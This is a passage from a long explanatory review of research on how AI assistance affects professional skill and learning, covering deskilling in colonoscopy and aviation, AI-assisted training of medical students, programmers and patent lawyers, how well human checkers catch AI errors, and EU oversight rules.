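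The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly survived. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the system that tells pilots how to steer. Yet when they flew this way on arrival at the airport, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They kept to their speed somewhat less well than with the autopilot on, but the difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them. None of them still practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to, they strayed from the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. They also struggled to recognise failing instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

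Pilots' minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Their performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered when they used automation. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

The experiment tested each pilot only once and had no group that had flown without automation, so it can't show that the pilots had once been better. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives more direct evidence. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, but the pilots had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were. The evidence on manual skill is mixed, though. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues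 cite a study in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

Similarly, the Polish doctors guided the camera to the far end of the bowel in about 99% of colonoscopies both before and after the AI was introduced. But the AI never steered the camera, so this doesn't show that doctors would keep their manual skill if it did.

### Whether the loss matters

van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing some skill isn't harmful in itself. If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. The loss becomes dangerous, in their view, only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

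Some lost skills may never be needed again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade remembers wondering how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

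Margondai and colleagues point to calculators as another reassuring example. Reviews covering dozens of classroom studies found that pupils who used them became better at calculation and problem-solving. But those pupils were still learning mathematics, so the finding is weak evidence about whether experts keep a skill they have stopped using.

Chehade's example comes from memory, not from a study of what happened to patients during those years. Surgery also differs from colonoscopy because a surgeon usually finds out when a keyhole operation goes wrong, and can call for help. If an endoscopist and the AI both miss a polyp, she gets no sign of it, and the patient may not find out for years.

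How much the loss matters depends on how good the AI is and how often it is unavailable. Suppose the AI marks 90% of the polyps that the camera shows, and the doctor's detection rate for those polyps falls from 80% to 70%. If they miss polyps independently, together they will miss 3% instead of 2%. Without the AI, she will miss 30% instead of 20%. A hospital with a reliable tool might accept the first change but not the second. If she has also become less thorough about showing the camera the whole bowel, the AI can't detect polyps in the parts she misses, however accurate it is.

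Tanner also reports remarks that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, made at a *Newsweek* conference on AI in health. He said that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI isn't there, and that part of his job is to think about which skills clinicians need to keep. For colonoscopy, the strongest candidate is a thorough search of the bowel, because current tools depend on it. A hospital could more safely let doctors lose skills that the AI performs well and whose failures are easy to notice. (Trainees raise a separate problem, since they may never form the skill at all.)

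### Finding the cause and how long it lasts

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in a random order. To find out whether AI causes a loss of skill, researchers should randomise the doctors as well as the patients. For six months, some doctors would use AI on most days and others would never use it. Throughout, both groups would do some colonoscopies without AI on randomly assigned patients. A change in the patients or the workload would then affect both groups.

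A study would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, if every result were independent. It would probably need two or three times as many, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

The researchers should record how long each inspection takes and how much of the bowel the doctor examines. They should also regularly show all the doctors the same videos, which contain a known number of polyps. A doctor who still spots the polyps on video but finds fewer in her patients has probably started to search less carefully. One who misses them on video too may have lost some ability to recognise them.

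After six months, the doctors using AI would stop, and the researchers would test them again after a week, a month and a year. If their performance recovered within a week, the AI had probably changed their habits. A slower recovery would suggest they had lost skill and had to rebuild it through practice.

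## Whether learners still form skill

An experienced endoscopist whose search has become careless can probably relearn it because she once did it well, but a trainee who has worked with AI since her first day may never have learned it. Ke, Jin and colleagues make this argument in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*. According to *When AI performs, what remains?*, a 2026 review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues of how AI affects people's abilities, Ke, Jin and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for good work that depends on the AI.

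If the levelling view is right, people with the most left to learn gain the most from AI, but the same help could deprive them of the practice that made earlier generations expert. *Borrowed expertise*, a Brookings essay, is about what happens when a whole generation loses the conditions for building expertise.

### Teaching the learner or doing her work

AI can improve a learner's work either by teaching her skills she can use without it or by doing part of the work for her, which leaves her no more skilled. Nobody can tell which has happened from work she does with the AI's help. For example, a junior programmer who asks the AI why her code fails and one who asks it to fix the code can both hand in working code.

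Researchers can separate a learner's own skill from the AI's help by later testing her without AI alongside similar learners who never had it. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 336 master's students at a large Chinese teaching hospital, none of whom had learned to read scans. After a one-hour lecture on lung disease, the students spent 25 minutes going through ten cases with an instructor. The instructor also showed a randomly chosen half of the students an AI's output, which outlined the suspicious spot, listed its measurements and estimated the probability of cancer.

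All the students then judged whether the spots on 30 scans were cancer. Again, a random half had the AI, which was right on 25 of the 30. The table shows the share of scans each group judged correctly.

| | Judged scans without AI | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 68% | 75% |
| Trained with AI | 71% | 81% |

When students read scans without AI, those who had trained with it did 3 points better than those who hadn't. Having the AI on the scans added 7 to 10 points, so it helped more as an adviser than as a teacher. Students who had trained with the AI and then worked alone raised fewer false alarms, but their detection rate for cancers was about 5 points lower. For lung cancer, the harm from missed cases could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

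Training with the AI did make students better at using it. They rejected 16% of its right answers, compared with 23% for students who first used it on the test. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers.

### When the AI does the work

In an Anthropic trial, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI impacts skill formation*, 2026) gave 52 developers a 35-minute programming task that used an unfamiliar Python library. A randomly chosen group could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o for help. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. Riva and colleagues report that the group with the assistant averaged about 50% and the other group 67%. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference could be from about 4 to 30 points.

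A developer who never uses that library again loses little by not learning it. But He and colleagues report that the quiz also showed weaker code reading and debugging, particularly among developers who had left the coding or debugging to the AI. Programmers need these skills to check AI-written code.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem among nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without it. In the exam, which everyone took without GPT-4, they scored 17% lower than the students who had never had access. A student who would otherwise have scored 60 on both would get about 89 in practice and 50 in the exam, so her teacher might not see a problem until the exam, when it was too late to help.

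Another group had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, which largely removed the harm. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to let students use AI, but it doesn't show that students learned more than they would have from ordinary practice.

Sometimes AI improves a learner's work but their knowledge stays about the same. In a randomised study of 117 university students that Riva and colleagues describe, ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to what students learned. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found something similar in an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, 2024). Consultants with ChatGPT did much better on data-science tasks outside their training, but afterwards showed no sign of having learned more data science than colleagues who worked without it.

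An unaided test can exaggerate the harm if it comes straight after people lose the AI. In experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), 1,222 people did short arithmetic and reading tasks. Some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes before the researchers removed it. These people then solved fewer problems than those who had never had it, and gave up more often. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to lose the ability to do arithmetic, so they may have been annoyed or slow to adjust, as Riva and colleagues point out.

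### Practice that carried over

In other experiments, people who practised with AI did better without it. He and his colleagues ran a second study with 240 students, in which one group used the AI for the first 15 scans and then judged 15 more alone. They got 88% of those right, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI (the margin of error puts the difference between 6 and 14 points). This time the students who had practised with the AI also found more of the cancers.

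This result fits poorly with the idea that complete answers prevent learning, because the AI gave the students its whole answer. He and colleagues argue that keeping the scan on the screen mattered, because the students could look at the spot, see the AI's interpretation of it, and work out how the two were related. By contrast, someone who asks for a whole program in one sentence never sees most of the steps between the request and the code.

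Another, simpler explanation is that the AI served as an answer key. The published method doesn't mention telling participants the true diagnoses of the practice scans, so students with the AI had answers that were usually right, while the others had none. The hospital knew the true diagnosis in every case, from tissue samples or three years of follow-up. An instructor could therefore have given students a better answer key than the AI, but the experiment doesn't test that alternative.

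*Coach not crutch* (2025) describes cover-letter writing experiments that also suggest people learn from a good example. Writers who practised with an AI tool did better afterwards than those who practised alone, but no better than those who only read an AI-written letter and couldn't edit it.

The benefit can last at least a few days. In *Experimental evidence on the learning impact of generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Those who could use ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without AI, and were still ahead a week later. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. They were also more likely to break the rule against using AI in the test, so undetected cheating could have inflated the gain.

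Most of these experiments compare learners who use AI with learners who work alone, which is a low standard for judging a teacher. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) set a higher one in a trial where 194 physics undergraduates learned one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-designed class with active exercises. Riva and colleagues report that students learned more from the tutor, in less time. Kestin and Miller's team had built the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, so an ordinary chatbot might not do as well. The trial also covered only one course and tested students immediately after each lesson.

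Law students seem to have benefited from using an ordinary model. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 second- and third-year students four legal tasks in sequence. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first task, which involved synthesising legal material, and the other used it only as a final editor. The students who used AI early did better later, when they worked without it.

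If the later tasks drew on the same legal material, the early users may simply have understood that material better. That would be a benefit, because a lawyer who understands the cases gives better advice. But it wouldn't show that they had become better at synthesising cases, which is the skill they would need for the next client.

### Three months of patent drafting

The trials described so far lasted minutes or hours, and the last test came at most a week later. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers for three months. They recruited 133 lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google and randomly gave 90 of them an AI drafting tool to use in their daily work, while the other 43 worked without it.

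The lawyers drafted parts of a patent from an imaginary inventor's notes after about ten days and again after about 90, and those with the AI tool could use it. At the end, everyone also corrected a patent draft full of mistakes without AI. Such drafts can contain "patent profanity", patent lawyers' term for words such as "must" or "essential" that needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Attorneys from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used AI.

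The tool improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at ten days and 0.38 at 90 days, and it helped junior lawyers (less than seven years' experience) more than senior ones. Among the lawyers who had used AI, only the senior ones did better on average than their peers on the correction task. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the junior lawyers' scores included more strong ones and more weak ones. Autor concludes that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

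That conclusion depends on very few junior lawyers. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the experiment. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean-language summary, reports that only 24 of those were junior. The margins of error in the table are rough and ignore any adjustments that Autor and colleagues made.

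| Lawyers | Had used AI | Had not | Difference on the unaided task | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 45 | 22 | +0.45 SD | ±0.5 |
| Junior | 17 | 7 | No average gain | ±0.9 |

The trial is only weak evidence that experienced lawyers learn more from AI than inexperienced ones, because the gap between the two groups' gains has a margin of error of about one standard deviation, more than twice the gap itself. The junior lawyers could have gained as much as the senior ones, or lost a good deal. The split in the junior lawyers' scores is also hard to interpret, because seven people are too few to show how widely scores would vary without AI.

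The correction task may also have favoured lawyers who had used the tool, because an AI wrote the flawed draft and they had probably spent three months revising AI-written text. Senior lawyers may have gained more from that practice because they already knew what a good patent looks like. Nobody tested whether either group could still draft a patent alone, the skill a drafting tool seems most likely to weaken.

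Autor (2025) registered the trial as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* and planned to recruit up to 350 lawyers and have them correct drafts in both rounds. In the finished study, the lawyers corrected drafts only at the end, so the study can't show how much any of them improved. Google made the tool, paid the direct costs and employs six of the seven authors.

### What separates the good results from the bad

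People often suggest that learners try a problem before they see the AI's answer. Riva and colleagues propose this for people who are still building a skill, though they say it still needs testing. The suggestion makes sense because a wrong attempt shows a learner what she doesn't understand.

But the evidence here doesn't show that a first attempt is necessary. The medical students saw the AI's output while they judged the practice scans, and they still learned. The Minnesota students who used AI from the start did better than those who had to begin alone. Neither study compared giving students the same AI before and after a first attempt, so attempting the task first might have helped them even more.

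It seems to matter more whether the learner can finish the task without doing the part she is meant to learn. A student given a complete solution to an equation can just copy it. The students reading scans could have copied the AI too, but they evidently kept examining the scans themselves. While they had the AI, those in the second study rejected 76% of its wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones. He and colleagues offered cash prizes to the best performers, and think such motivation is probably necessary for AI to teach anything. A student with a deadline and no prize may have less reason to work through the problem herself.

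Learners who ask AI for explanations instead of answers also tend to do better. Developers in the Anthropic trial who asked conceptual questions did better on the quiz, and undergraduates who had AI explain ideas remembered more a week later than those who had it write for them. However, the learners chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or known enough to ask a good question, and might have learned more with any tool.

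The mathematics trial is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which students got hints and which got full solutions. But learners don't always need an explanation. In their second study, He and colleagues trained a third group of students with a version of the AI that showed only the outline and the probability of cancer. On the last 15 scans, read without AI, these students were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had trained without it. That gain is at least as large as the 3-point gain from the full version in the first study, though the two studies scored different numbers of scans.

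AI can add feedback or take it away. On the practice scans, it gave students something to check their judgement against. In programming, the error message is the feedback, and a developer who pastes it into a chatbot may never work out what it meant. At a law firm, a junior whose AI-assisted draft contains fewer obvious mistakes may get fewer corrections from her supervisor, and so less teaching. Autor's registration included a plan to count the rounds of review that real patent drafts went through, which would help test this.

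A learner who treats an AI's answers as feedback can also pick up its mistakes. He and colleagues warn that novices trained with the same AI may make the same errors, which would make a second opinion less useful. Their figures only slightly support this. When they combined three students' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose about 2 points whether or not the students had trained with AI.

### Trainees in hospitals

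Little direct evidence from medical training supports Ke, Jin and colleagues' warning about never-skilling. The clearest losses come from programming and school mathematics, and the Polish colonoscopy study was about doctors who were already trained. In the closest experiments so far, He and colleagues found that AI can help medical novices learn. But those students spent an afternoon on one narrow task with the scan in front of them, while a resident may ask a chatbot for a diagnosis, a treatment plan and the note that records them.

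He and colleagues cite one finding from actual practice that supports the warning. Sundaresan and Guler (2025) found that performance improved more slowly with experience in organisations that adopted systems that recommend clinical decisions. The systems may have weakened learning, or they may have raised early performance and left less room for improvement. Either explanation fits the finding, and testing people without the system would show which is correct.

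A hospital also has a reason to neglect the problem. Residents get practice by doing work the hospital needs, such as writing notes and making the first reading of scans. AI can speed up this work immediately, but the loss of practice may not show for years, perhaps after the resident has moved to another hospital. He et al. make the same point about firms in general, arguing that the managers who adopt AI seldom bear the consequences when their staff never develop skills.

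Trainees don't need to learn every skill their seniors have. Riva and colleagues suggest deciding which skills to protect by how important they are and how much harm lacking them would do when the AI fails. For a radiology resident, that probably means reading scans well enough to notice a bad AI answer, even if she never writes another report from scratch.

### What nobody has measured

Three months is long for an experiment, but a profession takes years to learn. None of these trials followed people through a full apprenticeship or residency, retested them more than a week after they stopped using AI, or measured what happened to patients or clients. A small loss of skill seen in one afternoon could disappear with ordinary practice, or it could grow if people keep working the same way.

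Professional exams in medicine and law are already one useful measure of learning, if candidates sit them without AI. Researchers could compare the results of trainees whose hospitals or firms adopted AI in different years. Exams test knowledge better than practical skills, so the trainees would also need to read a set of scans or correct a contract unaided.

Few students or junior professionals will now agree to avoid AI for several years as a comparison group, and those who do may be unusual in other ways. Researchers could more realistically give everyone AI, randomly assign some trainees to work without it one day a week, and test whether that day is enough for them to learn.

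The patent trial can't fill this gap, even if the researchers test the same lawyers again. The group without the tool gained access after the three months, so a later test would compare two groups that had both used it. The senior lawyers are also a poor guide to how the junior ones will develop. They had at least seven years' experience by 2025 or 2026, so they all learned to draft patents before ChatGPT existed.

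## Who should check AI output, and when

Employers who use AI for serious work usually make someone responsible for checking its output. That person can correct a mistake only if she notices that something may be wrong, knows the right answer or how to find it, and has the time and authority to change the decision. If each of these conditions holds 80% of the time, she will correct only about half of the AI's mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

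She can also manage the earlier steps and fail at the last, as the radiology residents did when they graded breast images correctly but changed some of their recommendations to match the AI's wrong risk estimates.

### Where different checkers fall short

| Checker | Notices the error | Knows better | Has time and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, for her own decisions |
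| Novice | Sometimes | Sometimes | May lack authority |
| Practising expert | Often, but less so when the AI fails to flag something | Usually | May lack time |
| Expert who has stopped practising | Less often than before | Less often than before | Has authority |

Lay users can ignore a chatbot's advice, but they seldom know when they should. In the Oxford trial, people picked the right conditions from a chatbot's suggestions only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

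Novices sometimes know enough to catch an AI's mistake but defer to it anyway. Inexperienced readers did this when an AI marked false aneurysms on brain scans that they had mostly rated as normal when working alone. A junior doctor may also hesitate to overrule a tool that her seniors chose.

Experts catch more errors in AI output than non-experts do, but not reliably. When the suggested grade for a mammogram was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong grade more than half the time. An expert who approves hundreds of outputs a day, nearly all of them right, also has good reason to check each one quickly.

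An expert who has stopped practising is the hardest to identify, because she keeps her title and authority while her ability declines. The Boeing 747 pilots struggled to recognise failing instruments after researchers disabled the warnings. The evidence is weaker for doctors, because follow-up studies haven't replicated the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres.

### A qualified person approves everything

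The simplest arrangement is for a qualified person to approve every output. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises the best argument for this, by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They agree that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that however accurate it becomes, it can't take over the responsibility for weighing the patient's circumstances, accepting the risk of a treatment and answering for the result.

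This argument is strong for treatment, where two patients with the same tumour may reasonably want different things, but weaker for having a doctor approve every diagnosis, because she can be accountable for an answer she had no real way to check.

A person may also have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without predictions from an AI that saw only the image. (Yu and colleagues' study of 140 radiologists used data from the same experiment.) The history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

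The AI's predictions did not reduce their average error, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. They also made reading about 4% slower. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. In simplified form:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give full weight to both her own view (d = 1) and the AI's prediction (b = 1), counting only what the prediction added to what she had already seen. The radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight (d = 0.88) but gave the AI's prediction much less (b = 0.26). They also treated the two as independent, even though both came from the same X-ray.

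Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 30%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 30%. This gives her no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, even at a quarter of its full weight, she will move to about 38%.

Giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its value, but counting the same evidence twice can make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. In the experiment, AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out.

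### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work on separate cases, because a radiologist with AI was the best choice in few of them. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. Radiologists did better without seeing the AI's prediction when that prediction was uncertain.

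The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI should decide it alone or a radiologist should, with or without seeing the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 a case and the AI nothing, and estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm matters half as much as a miss. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything alone, giving them 51% of cases in this way would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 a case.

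The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on how radiologists currently use the AI's advice. If they combined it perfectly with the other evidence, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with AI, so better training could change how cases should be divided.

Nobody has tried this policy in a hospital. It also covers only one finding at a time, and a radiologist who still has to look for a broken rib saves little time when the AI has already checked the lungs. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they receive only those where the AI's prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusion holds for generative AI, whose output may be a long document instead of a probability.

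A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more cautious division on real patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI decided whether a second should read it too and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

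| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. It used this measure because interval cancers include those that screening missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, but the 12% claim overstates the result because the margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI screening was no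 more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists.

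MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can safely drop the second human reader for some mammograms. It can't show whether the AI's sorting of mammograms or its help with detection found the extra cancers, because the AI group had both. It also didn't test whether the AI could safely decide any cases alone, which Agarwal and colleagues propose.

The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether radiologists benefit from seeing the AI's output. One possible reason is that Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists only a probability, which gave them nothing to inspect. Radiologists can more easily check output that points to a particular spot.

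### The AI as second reader

A hospital can instead have the doctor answer first and then show her the AI's answer. She examines every case herself without knowing whether the AI has flagged anything, so a lack of flags can't lead her to cut her search short, and she keeps practising. The AI may then catch something she missed. But the hospital saves no time, because she still does all of her usual work.

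Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a system built on GPT-4. A randomly chosen group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards. In both groups, the system then showed where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

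| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 9 points higher (margin of error 1 to 16 points).

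This result doesn't show that AI should generally go first, because the AI was more accurate than the doctors on these cases, and anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. A test of how well doctors check AI output would compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues' experiment gave only a hint that doctors defer more when they see the advice first.

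The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so looking at each case twice may explain some of that group's improvement. After seeing the AI's answer, these doctors improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the earlier trial in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians, and the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. They attribute the improvement to how their system structures the work. This explanation is plausible, but the trials tested different doctors at different times, and the later group may have been more used to AI.

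The trial also exposed a flaw in this kind of second opinion. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor answered first and 3% when the AI did. A second reader who has seen the first reader's answer is less likely to catch her mistakes. Developers could fix this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

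The doctors took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, which is a better estimate of the time the procedure adds when people follow it. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that is about half an hour.

All six of those doctors were in the group that had to answer first, and they made up 14% of it. Some had pasted in only the case, without their own answer. A third of the group asked the AI nothing further after reading its analysis, compared with 11% of the others. Having to answer first doesn't seem to have put many doctors off the tool, because 95% of the group said they would use it in their daily work, about the same share as among doctors who saw the AI first. But these doctors had agreed to take part in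 a short study, and on a busy ward some might type any answer just to see the AI's.

### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

A checker corrects some of the AI's mistakes, but she also overrules some of its right answers. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. The checker corrects a share s of its wrong answers and overrules a share f of its right ones. The final decisions are more accurate than the AI alone only if

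(1 − p)·s > p·f, or equivalently s/f > p/(1 − p)

To overrule as many wrong answers as right ones, a person checking an AI that is right 85% of the time must be about 6 times as likely to overrule a given wrong answer as a given right one. That ratio rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy.

The selective expert in the first section's worked example was right 90% of the time alone. She kept her own answer in 90% of the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, so she would correct 81% of the AI's mistakes, and she would overrule only 4% of its right answers. The ratio of those two rates is about 20, which means she can improve on any AI that is up to about 95% accurate, even though she is less accurate herself. If the AI is more accurate than that, having her check every case makes the results worse.

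The novice in the worked example, who yields to the AI in 90% of disagreements, can improve on the AI's accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. A person less accurate than the AI can therefore still be a good checker, but only if she is good at choosing when to disagree.

Most people in the experiments so far were not good enough at checking AI output. In Vaccaro and colleagues' collection of experiments, people who worked with an AI more accurate than themselves generally did worse than the AI alone. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also scored slightly below the AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

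The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each mistake the selective expert corrects would have done five times as much harm as each one she introduces, her checking remains worthwhile until the AI is about 99% accurate. A hospital could use this to decide what needs checking. For example, a doctor might review every patient the AI would send home, and could keep them in but not cancel the AI's alarms. The hospital would catch some dangerous misses but would also run more unnecessary tests.

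### Showing the AI's reasoning

Designers can also try to make mistakes easier to notice by showing how the AI reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly gave them no AI help, GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

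| What radiologists saw | First diagnosis right (AI alone) | Gain over radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. But the AI also gave better advice in that format. Its first diagnosis was right in three more of the 20 cases than in the list format. If radiologists followed the first diagnosis in about two thirds of those cases, that alone would explain the whole gap of 9.7 points between the two groups. (The right answer was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases, so radiologists who read it to the end had as good a chance of seeing it.)

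The 7.2-point advantage over the bare diagnosis is harder to explain this way, because the step-by-step advice was right in only one more case, or 5% of the total. But the margin of error runs from almost nothing to 14 points, and the advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the researchers allowed for differences between the radiologists.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that step-by-step advice makes radiologists more accurate, but weak evidence that it makes them better at checking the advice. Researchers could test whether it improves checking by showing every participant the same correct and incorrect diagnoses and varying only the explanation. When Xu and colleagues did this with lay people, the explanations mainly made them follow more of the advice. Radiologists might do better because they know enough to find a faulty step.

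### Keeping checkers in practice

Hospitals have begun to worry that their doctors may lose the ability to check AI. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health examines every AI tool before its trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Tanner quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health asking what hospitals owe the next generation of clinicians as AI takes on difficult diagnoses.

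One safeguard is to schedule some work without AI, but the evidence that this preserves skill is indirect and mixed. Both the Polish and the Japanese endoscopists regularly worked without AI, yet unaided detection fell only in the Polish group. If that fall was a loss of skill, then doing some unaided work doesn't guarantee that doctors keep their skill.

Unaided work can also harm patients. If a hospital's tool helps as much as those in the colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, doctors working without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients.

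A hospital can avoid this problem, and also measure its doctors' skill, by having them practise on old cases with known answers. If a radiologist is right about 85% of the time, a test of 200 scans would estimate her accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Old cases work less well for colonoscopy, because a doctor watching a video can't practise steering the camera to find hidden polyps.

Having doctors answer first may be another way to keep them in practice without withholding the AI from anyone. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and a doctor who must commit to a diagnosis can't simply watch. None of the studies described here tested whether this works over months or years. A hospital that introduces AI could find out by randomly assigning some doctors to answer first and testing all its doctors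 without AI a year later.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. Under *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

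Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

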